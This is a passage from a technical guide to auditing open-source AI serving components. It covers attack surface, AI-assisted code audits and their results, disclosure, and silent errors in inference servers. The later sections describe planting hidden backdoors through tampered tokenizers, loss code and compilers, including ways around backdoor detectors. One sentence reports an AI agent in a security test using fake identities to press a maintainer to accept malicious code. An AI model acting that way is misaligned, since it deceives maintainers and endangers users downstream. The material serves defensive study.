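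The row on features matters most for the shop. Its chatbot answers typed questions, so if the shop had been running vLLM 0.14.0 with a text model, a scanner would have reported a critical flaw that no customer could reach. The shop should still have upgraded, since somebody might later have switched to a video model without considering the decoder. A team that needed video could have accepted files only from its own storage, converted them to one common format in a sandbox, and passed only the results to vLLM. The team in the earlier example that forked vLLM at 0.14.0 has the flaw until it copies the fix into its fork.

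The records also understate the problem for other users of the decoder. OSV lists vLLM as the affected package, so this entry won't alert developers of other products that pass strangers' videos to the same version of OpenCV. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, classifies the weakness only as sensitive information in a log file. That category covers the leaked address but not the overflow, so someone sorting flaws by category could mistake it for a minor leak.

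### Unneeded code in 25 open-source projects

vLLM's maintainers repaired the decoder problem after somebody found it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried limiting what strangers can reach before anyone finds a flaw. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing a vulnerability tells a defender nothing about the ones that remain, whereas blocking access to code makes all its unknown flaws harder to exploit. The attack surface is the part of a program that an attacker can reach.

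Rohlf's team had Claude examine 25 widely used projects, with more than five million lines of C, C++, Java, PHP and Python. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected a security control. Claude looked for code that the default settings exposed for no purpose, code that ran before the relevant security check, and combinations of settings that weakened a protection. It reported 493 issues.

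Eleven of the projects were meant to serve only people who log in, but all eleven unintentionally exposed code that outsiders could reach without logging in. Claude found 93 unneeded features exposed this way, 37 places where code ran or saved information before login, and 61 combinations of settings that weakened the login. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) includes Anthropic's caveat that the findings in this group were not immediately exploitable on their own.

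Across all 25 projects, Claude found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning and whose effect the documentation did not explain. Of these, 94 disabled a security control. Four unrelated projects had the same problem with rules that block computers by name. If an administrator blocks `bad.example.com`, the server needs a reverse DNS lookup to find each visitor's name, because it receives only a numerical address such as 203.0.113.7. If another setting turns lookups off, the server compares the blocked name with the number, finds no match and lets the visitor in. A rule that admits only named computers would fail more safely, because a visitor who doesn't match stays out.

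The oldest conflict had existed for 21 years. One setting required every client to prove its identity with a certificate, and another was supposed to delay that check. Together they disabled the check, so the server accepted anyone. A reviewer who examined each setting separately would have approved both, so the assumption table has to cover the combination of settings the product uses.

Claude confirmed findings by recording which code ran. When it proposed blocking unneeded default code, it ran the project's own tests and a separate set of regression tests on both the original and modified programs, and the results had to be identical. It left to people any changes that would affect other configurations. These checks support the claim that the code was reachable, but Anthropic chose the projects and plans to include the method in its own scanning service. The counts also don't show how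 many administrators use the risky combinations, or therefore how many servers are vulnerable.

### The OpenSSH example

Closing off one unneeded feature can take a lot of work, as OpenSSH shows. Its server program, sshd, included about 4,500 lines of experimental code for ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the method was off by default. But sshd processed a client's key before checking whether the settings allowed that type of key, so a stranger could reach the code even if the server's administrator had excluded the method.

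The maintainers moved the check ahead of the processing in version 10.5. Claude then found two ways around it. A client could give the wrong type for its key, and certificates could reach the signature code by another path. Version 10.6 put the checks inside the code that reads the key, where they examine the type recorded in the key itself. Help Net Security reports that this cut the OpenSSH code reachable before login by about a fifth in a default build.

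Anthropic did not report a vulnerability in the 4,500 lines, so the benefit is a reduction in risk that nobody can measure directly. OpenSSH 10.6 now enables a finished signature method that combines ML-DSA-44 with an older one (OpenSSH, 2026), so servers that accept it need some of this code again. It is unclear how much of the saving they keep. A vetter therefore has to revise the row on needed features with each release.

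### Ray and the question of fault

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run a model that is too large for one machine. Ray's job-submission interface runs commands sent over the network on the cluster, and for years it did not require a login. That was reasonable for a research group whose members trusted each other and worked behind a firewall. Ray's documentation described this assumption and told users to keep clusters on a controlled network.

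Many users left their Ray clusters open to the internet. In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed other flaws from the same period but declined to treat this one as a flaw, and the CVE record notes the dispute. In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months, stealing passwords and access tokens and using the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 Oligo described a new wave of attacks and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, up from a few thousand during the first wave. Some of these may be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

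Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit. A login could not limit what a user did afterwards, so the protection had to come from the network, which only the operator controls. This is a good argument about malicious users with accounts, but the attackers in Oligo's reports were strangers, and a login would have stopped most of them. Oligo also pointed out that Ray's guide for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, told people to make the dashboard accept connections from every network, so a user could follow the official instructions and still lack the network protection Anyscale assumed. According to Oligo, the dispute also made the flaw easier to miss, because scanners often left out a CVE that the vendor rejected.

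An operator who puts Ray on the internet without reading its security page is making a mistake, but once a maintainer knows that thousands of users do this, changing the default is more practical than expecting every user to read the page. Anyscale moved in this direction in 2024 with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. Ray 2.52, released in late 2025, added an optional login token.

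OpenSSH's maintainers go further in protecting users who ignore their advice. They already advised in their documentation against compressing connections that mix trusted and untrusted traffic, because an attacker might recover secrets from the compressed size. In version 10.6 they disabled the part of compression that causes the leak, accepting that compression would work less well for everyone. They also began rejecting certain characters in command-line usernames to protect programs that pass untrusted text to OpenSSH, while repeating that no program should do this.

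A month later, the OpenSSH maintainers warned that attackers could get past the password check on Linux systems that use musl, a small version of the standard C library, without PAM, the usual Linux login system. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reproduces the warning. Alpine Linux was among the affected systems, but the same sshd was safe on systems with the more common glibc library, such as the Ubuntu in NVIDIA's image. The maintainers placed the root cause outside OpenSSH but released a workaround the day after they learned of the problem. The case suggests adding a row to the assumption table for the system libraries a component relies on, especially when a team moves a program into a smaller container image.

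Not every project gives adopters this much help. vLLM's maintainers, like Ray's, leave the protection of traffic between machines to the operator's network. The shop's team should copy each documented assumption into the table, name a person responsible for keeping it true, and test it from outside. If the documentation requires a private network, somebody should try to connect from a computer elsewhere on the internet, and try again whenever the network settings change.

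## Auditing the code itself

An assumption table depends on the team knowing what a component does, but documentation rarely describes a component's flaws. Nobody could have learned from vLLM's manual that a malicious video might let an attacker take over the server, because someone first had to examine the code. An audit is a planned examination of the code. The auditors agree on which version to examine and a time limit, look for ways to misuse the code, and record what they found and which parts they did not examine.

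### Choosing what to audit

NVIDIA's image for gpt-oss-120b lists 365 packages, more than any shop can afford to have someone read. To find accidental flaws, a vetter should start with the code that strangers can send data to, especially code in C or C++, where a miscalculated length can let an attacker overwrite memory. In the shop's chatbot, this is the code that receives and parses web requests. Any agent tool that can start a refund should come soon after, because customers' messages influence how the model uses it. Forked and copied code should also come early, since few people outside the team have read it. The video decoder on a text-only server can come last, because blocking it takes less work than auditing it.

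A vetter looking for planted code should check packages in a different order. A Python package can run code as soon as a program imports it, and some packages run code during installation. A small text-formatting helper that never touches a customer's message can therefore steal the server's passwords as easily as vLLM could. The vetter should start with packages where someone could easily have slipped something in, such as those with a new maintainer, a release that has no matching source, or a sudden update after years of silence. Comparing packages with their source takes little enough work to do for most of the list, so the auditors can save their reading time for the few that stand out.

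### The threat model

Before reading any code, auditors write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they control and what they could gain. Without one, auditors can't tell whether a behaviour is a flaw or intended. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, gives the example of a library function that runs commands in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). The function is a vulnerability only if running commands is an unintended side effect, and attackers can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it.

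Mistakes about the threat model can waste more time than mistakes about the code. curl is a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for security work, scanned curl's 178,000 lines and sent the results to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026). curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

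The shop's threat model would include at least three attackers: a customer who types messages, the author of a package or model, and someone who has broken into another machine on the same network. vLLM unpickles messages from other machines, which matters only for the third attacker, and only if the shop spreads its model over several machines.

### Reading the code

A reader starts where outside data enters and follows it. In the earlier example of a copied message-receiving file, the reader would begin at `sock.recv()`, note that anyone who can connect controls the data it returns, and see that data go straight into `pickle.loads`. Reading also finds rules the code should enforce but doesn't, such as that an order must belong to the customer asking about it. The developer ikonst reasoned about redis-py's design and warned about its connections three months before the ChatGPT leak.

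Reading code is slow, and people miss a lot. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. A team may therefore gain more from a second independent reader than from a more senior one. Planted code is harder to spot because its author is trying to hide it, as when Jia Tan disabled a security feature in XZ Utils with one stray full stop.

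### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. The simplest search for patterns, such as any call to `pickle.loads`. More advanced tools follow data through the code. The auditor lists where untrusted data enters and which operations are dangerous, and the tool reports each path between them. Such a tool could find the ShadowMQ pattern even when one function opens the socket and another unpickles the message.

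Static analysis can cover thousands of files in minutes, but it also reports paths that can't occur. It tends to lose track of data when Python calls a compiled library or chooses a function by name at runtime. It won't detect a missing check unless someone has written a rule for that check.

Planted code is often hard for these tools to distinguish from normal code, since many honest programs also read files and open network connections. *Bad Snakes* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2023) tested several tools for detecting malicious Python packages. The tools flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages, and some of their rules fired more often on harmless packages than on malicious ones. PyPI's administrators considered even a 0.01% false alarm rate too high. If a registry received 10,000 releases a day, a 15% rate would mean up to 1,500 false alarms daily. The shop's job is easier because it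 has fewer packages to check. At 15%, the 170 Python packages in NVIDIA's image would produce about 26 false alarms on the first check, which one person could work through in a few days. Later checks would cover only the packages that had changed.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The auditor writes a harness, a small program that passes raw bytes to the function under test, and supplies some valid files. The fuzzer changes these files at random, records which lines of code each variant reaches, and makes more variants from the ones that reach new lines. A write past the end of a buffer doesn't always cause a crash, so auditors usually compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks and stops the program at the first bad access.

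Fuzzing suits decoders and parsers written in C and C++, such as those in Pillow and FFmpeg. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects continuously since 2016, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Such fuzzing can leave little for later auditors to find. The Mythos report on curl predicted that the most heavily fuzzed parts, such as the code that handles web addresses, would probably yield nothing, and the scan found no problems there.

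A fuzzer that looks for crashes misses faults that produce normal-looking output. In the redis-py leak, for example, the server received a well-formed reply that belonged to someone else. Differential testing can catch some of these faults by running two versions of a program on the same input and reporting any difference. This makes it useful for checking a fork or an upgrade. According to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*, OpenAI reports that with AI models, setting up fuzzing can now take a day and differential testing days, instead of weeks or months.

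Someone who plants code can choose a trigger that a fuzzer will almost never hit. If only one eight-byte value triggers a backdoor, a random guess has about one chance in 18 quintillion of matching it. The XZ backdoor was even more selective, accepting only commands signed with its author's private key. Tan also interfered with the fuzzing of XZ. According to Cox's timeline, Tan had OSS-Fuzz's bug reports for XZ sent to Tan's own address in 2023, and later switched off, in fuzzing builds only, a feature that the backdoor went on to use.

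### Running the code under observation

Auditors can also run a component on an isolated machine and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. This is a direct test for code that steals data, because the data has to leave the machine. They can also put fake passwords and keys where such code would look and see whether anything reads them.

The test also detects features that nobody is hiding. vLLM, for example, sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers unless the administrator turns this off. The vLLM documentation describes this, but an administrator who hadn't read that page would learn of it from the unexpected connection.

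Accidental faults may appear only under realistic conditions, such as the cancelled requests that triggered the redis-py leak. Measuring speed and memory errors also helps, since that is how Freund found the XZ backdoor.

This method can miss planted code that acts only after a certain date, on a certain company's machines or in response to a secret message. XZ's build script, for example, stayed inactive on most set-ups. The test machine should therefore match the real server as closely as possible, and a week without suspicious activity on it does not prove that the component is safe.

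### Experiments with planted code

Few people have measured how well reviewers catch planted flaws, partly because it is hard to do so without deceiving the reviewers. In 2020 Wu and Lu, of the University of Minnesota, submitted small fixes to the Linux kernel under false names, with new flaws hidden in them. The Linux Foundation's advisory board later concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every faulty submission. That is reassuring, but there were only a handful of patches, and maintainers can ignore a patch without noticing its flaw. The maintainers objected that nobody had asked their permission, and the kernel project temporarily stopped accepting the university's contributions.

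AI models are good at detecting malicious packages of familiar kinds. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, tested two older OpenAI models on 5,115 packages, 2,180 of them malicious. Of the packages GPT-4 flagged, 99% were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97%, implying that it caught about 95% of the malicious packages.

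But 43% of the packages in that test were malicious, far more than anyone would meet in practice. The same scores imply that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the harmless packages. At that rate, if one package in a thousand were malicious, it would raise roughly seven false alarms for every real detection. The test also used known attacks, and a patient attacker like Tan would try to make a new one look different.

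Compiled files are harder to audit than source code. In early 2026 the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled copies of open-source servers and gave AI models tools for analysing machine code, but not the source. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, and many models raised false alarms on clean files. Several stronger models have been released since, so today's best would probably find more.

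In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agent used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

An auditor who finds a flaw often can't tell whether somebody planted it, because a skilled attacker can make a backdoor look like a careless mistake. The repair is the same either way, but if there is reason to suspect planting, someone should also examine everything else the same person contributed, as Collin did with Tan's changes.

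### The audit of Safetensors

The 2023 review of the Safetensors library is a good example of a published audit. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, which all publish models, commissioned Trail of Bits to do it before they made the format their default. The review covered only the format's description and the library that reads and writes the files. Unlike PyTorch or vLLM, the library is small enough for reviewers to read in full.

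The auditors found no way for a file to run code, but they found that the format's description was imprecise in places and that the loader accepted some malformed files. The loader did not check that the arrays listed in the header filled the whole file, so someone could leave a gap and put other data in it. This could make the file a polyglot, a file valid in two formats at once. A scanner might read it as harmless Safetensors while another program read it as something dangerous. The developers changed the loader to refuse files with gaps and added many of the tests the auditors had proposed.

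An audit's result applies to the version the auditors read. A vetter who relies on a published audit should check which commit it covers, how the code has changed since, how many people worked on the audit and for how long, and whether the developers fixed the problems it found.

### How AI models audit code

AI models now do much of the auditing. *Anthropic lancia OSS Scanner, scansioni di sicurezza gratuite con l’IA* (2026) reports that their score on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding flaws, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. At GitHub, Stöckli's team first has AI agents build the threat model by listing a project's components, entry points and user actions and what each is meant to do. The agents then work through many narrow tasks. The team began with missing access checks because models are good at noticing inconsistencies, such as a check that protects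 several web addresses but not a similar one. Newer models need less guidance, and too many instructions can limit their search, so the team drops any instruction that doesn't improve the results.

A researcher then checks each finding and decides whether it is worth reporting. Each report includes a working demonstration. The researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, answer questions and help test the repair, which Stöckli believes contributes to a fix rate of 95%. In a trial by GitHub and Microsoft, careful checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

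Stenberg, a frequent critic of AI companies' publicity, considers AI tools clearly better than older static analysers. They can detect mismatches between comments and code, misuse of outside libraries and violations of network protocols. They can also check code for platforms that the older tools could not. In Stenberg's experience, the flaws they find in curl are new examples of familiar kinds.

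### Anthropic's results

Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of flaws that Claude models have found in its search of open-source software, and pays six outside security firms to check some of them. These are the totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
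| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that "valid" includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix. The firms judge a finding before the maintainers see it, so they can't know how the maintainers will respond. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

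Judging how serious a flaw is seems to be harder than finding it. By May 2026, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be as serious as claimed, so Claude had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws.

The outside firms could not keep up with the models, so in October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to projects that sign up. No one at Anthropic checks the reports first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* reports that professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from a test of an early version on 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated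 known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

The published records describe accidental faults, mostly memory errors and missing checks, so the figures don't show how often the same models would notice code that somebody had planted.

### Criticism and replies

Maintainers had fixed few of the flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixed out of 37,966 findings from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the dashboard's 629 includes the 217. The larger figure covers every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not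 they replied to the report.

For an adopter who wants to know how many flaws have a fix, 629 is the better number. It is 12% of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received, which is the right comparison because nobody can fix a flaw they haven't heard about. That share is still low, and it doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes. VulnCheck also reported that the ledger gained just 15 fixes in two months while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000, and that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic.

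Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure than the number of valid findings, but a slow one. It had already argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that security was now limited by checking and repairing flaws, not finding them. It also points to flaws that companies find in their own software, which the dashboard leaves out. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and outsiders can't check it. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this lack of detail in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic's ledger answers part of the objection by listing a hash of each finding before publication, so that readers can later confirm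 that nobody has rewritten the details.

The most useful independent check comes from curl, which received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner on 5 November 2026. OSS Scanner had rated one as medium severity and the others as low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers had judged all of them within two weeks. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

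The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities, while 80% were ordinary bugs. Among other reports to curl earlier in the year, about 43% had turned out to be ordinary bugs. Some of the difference arose because curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. The project had also already fixed 200 to 300 bugs that other AI tools had found, so the easiest ones to find were gone.

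Other projects have had better results, and so has curl at other times. Stenberg said in October that the scanner had helped find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). The article also states that wolfSSL, a cryptography library, had received 74 reports, of which two were false and five had become CVEs.

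### The load on maintainers

Even accurate security reports take up maintainers' time. OpenSSL's security inbox went from receiving about nine messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers were running the same tools and reporting the same flaws.

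In 2025 curl received many invented vulnerability reports. According to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, these had practically disappeared by spring 2026, and the difficulty now is the large number of mostly accurate reports. These are also too long, and the people who send them still misjudge severity. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the project's key maintainers as overloaded. Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly so that more volunteers can help. Attackers can read them too, but Stenberg accepts that risk for flaws below high severity.

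Ordinary contributions have also become harder to review. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that 25% of proposed changes were low-quality AI output, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer (Carter, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, 2026). Three in four maintainers use AI to help vet contributions, but about a quarter have no process for checking AI-assisted code (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). Tired reviewers are more likely to approve planted code, so the extra work increases the risk to everyone who installs the software.

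Supporters reply that good reports save work. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He added that an attached exploit lets an engineer verify the flaw immediately. OSS Scanner is optional, and projects can pause it. Stenberg welcomed the bug reports but may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial. The service suits projects that have people to spare, but many of the small packages in an AI system have only one volunteer.

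A vetter who uses an AI scanner on the shop's components should check its findings before contacting anyone. A report to the maintainers should name the exact version, explain the problem in a few sentences, include a demonstration, and say how an attacker could reach the code. If the flaw is serious under the shop's threat model but not under the project's, the shop should probably restrict its use of the component and report the flaw as an ordinary bug.

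### Disclosure and checking the repair

Auditors usually report vulnerabilities privately and give maintainers a fixed time to respond before publishing. Anthropic now allows 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious ones and 45 for others, because another model may soon find the same flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic's deadlines don't apply to scanner reports that no person has reviewed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Shorter deadlines help adopters only if maintainers can meet them.

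Fixes need checking because the first attempt is often incomplete. redis-py needed two releases to stop its leak, and Claude found two ways around OpenSSH's first fix. When curl announces a fix, researchers with AI tools immediately search for gaps in it and for similar mistakes. An auditor should confirm that the demonstration of the flaw works on the old version and fails on the new one, then try variations of it, look for the same mistake in neighbouring code, and run the project's normal tests.

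These checks are especially important when an AI model wrote the patch. A study by the password company 1Password asked language models to patch six vulnerabilities with an average severity score above nine out of ten. The flaws were less than two months old, so the models couldn't have memorised the official repairs. Half of the patches didn't work, according to *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), in which Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, discusses it. Six vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable general rate, but curl's experience was similar. Some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix.

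Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy labels these patches as candidates and offers help with a finished version. The company's commercial scanning product requires a person to approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. That approval is worth little if the person only reads the patch and finds it plausible, because a patch can stop the demonstration in the report and leave the flaw reachable by another path. If the shop applies a patch to its own copy of a component, it should keep the demonstration as an automatic test and rerun it after every update.

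## Checking components that can change a model's answers

Most audits check whether a component lets an attacker steal data or take over a machine. A component that allows neither can still make a shop's chatbot give wrong answers. Several programs besides the model handle a customer's question, and a fault in any of them can change the reply without producing an error message.

The chat template, a short program supplied with the model, runs first. It joins the shop's instructions, the earlier messages and the new question into one text, with markers showing who wrote what. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Numerical libraries do the model's calculations on the GPU, often after a compiler has rearranged them to run faster. These calculations produce a score for every possible next token. Sampling code picks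 one, and the server repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training code, which sets the model's weights, and quantization tools, which shrink a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, are used before the chatbot goes into service.

A small edit to one of these components can change a model's answers. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023), a tampered tokenizer inserted a negative token before the name "Joe Biden", which made a sentiment model rate texts containing the name as negative without any change to its weights.

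### The XLA compiler fault

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three faults responsible. One involved XLA, a compiler that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. The chip in this case was Google's TPU, which Anthropic uses alongside NVIDIA and Amazon chips to run Claude.

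Claude picks each token at random from a shortlist, choosing more probable tokens more often. To keep out nonsense, the shortlist includes only the most probable tokens, up to where their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. When the temperature setting is zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU code occasionally dropped that token, and added a workaround.

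The cause was a difference in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor works in 32 bits, and by default XLA converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then get different results. As a simplified example, the 16-bit format stores 0.4015 as about 0.4023. If one operation records the highest probability in 16 bits and another searches in 32 bits for a token at least that probable, the search finds none, because 0.4015 is less than 0.4023.

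In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the cause. This exposed a different fault that the workaround had accidentally hidden. The fault was in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. It is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens on its list, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

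The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code also gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the change from Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to an exact version of the operation, which no longer slowed the system down much, and moved some related calculations to 32 bits.

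Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it tests changes on a small group of servers first. These checks missed the fault partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token and can still give a correct answer. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The other two faults made the problem harder to diagnose. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Some users saw problems and others saw none, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

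Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. The assumption table should also list workarounds. Before removing a workaround, a team should compare results with and without it at the batch sizes the live server uses.

### Silent errors in vLLM and SGLang

Open-source inference servers have many faults that make answers worse without any warning. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 reports of these silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored lower on benchmarks. Of the causes, 30.6% were in the server's general logic, 25.5% in its implementation of a particular model, and 24.5% in the specialised code that runs on the GPU. The remaining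 19.4% came from rounding alone, with no mistake in the logic.

A fault in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, by nearly 30%. On an arithmetic question about a food order, the model gave a total of $29 when run with Hugging Face's transformers library and $100 when run with the faulty vLLM. Developers spent months looking in the wrong places before tracing the problem to the code that controls how much of the preceding text some parts of the model use.

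These are ordinary bugs, so scanners that match versions against CVEs will rarely report them. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five engines, sorted their bugs into 28 root causes, and concluded that tests have to look for more than crashes.

### Tampered training code

Attackers can also cause wrong answers by planting a backdoor in a model. Here the word means a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers, not secret access to a machine.

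Training code matters to any team that trains or fine-tunes a model. A training program repeatedly computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the code that computes the loss. During training, their code copied some examples, added a trigger and the attacker's chosen answer to each copy, and included the copies in the loss. The attacker didn't need to see the training data or the finished model.

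| Model's task | Trigger | Normal accuracy, clean and tampered | Trigger worked, clean and tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Nine pixels make any photo a "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Rating film reviews | A director's name makes a review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
| Counting faces | One pixel makes the model identify four chosen people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

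The film-review case used a fork of the transformers library. At the time, the tests that came with three popular training libraries checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained). Checking its value is better but can still miss the attack, because quick tests usually start with an untrained model and the tampered code could wait until the model was nearly trained. The attack used extra time and memory, but few teams know how much a training run should need.

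Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also got past three kinds of defence: searching for small triggers, looking for unusual behaviour inside the model, and limiting the influence of unusual examples. Evading them reduced normal accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. They proposed that an expert check and sign a map of the calculation steps, which the training program would compare with the actual steps in every round. The comparison would reveal the attack's extra loss terms because they need extra passes through the model. This defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. The models were small by today's standards, but the results are still a reason to review changes to loss code line by line.

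### Compilers and faster modes

Thompson's argument that a compiler can add behaviour that no source code shows also applies to model compilers. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that inserted a trigger that always worked and did not change the model's answers to normal inputs.

Even a compiler that isn't malicious can activate a backdoor in a model. Computers round the result of each step, so changing the order of a calculation can change its last digits. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show a compiler replacing (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) ÷ √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equal but can give a slightly different result on a computer. In their tests, compiled and original models differed by about a millionth or less. They built models in which, when the input contained a trigger, this difference put the two versions on opposite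 sides of an internal threshold. The original stayed below it and answered normally, while the compiled version crossed it and gave the attacker's answer.

They tested six image models with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than random guessing, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96.6% of the time, and answers to normal inputs hardly changed. Further training weakened the trigger without removing it. On one model, its success rate fell from 100% to 24%, still above the 10% for a clean model.

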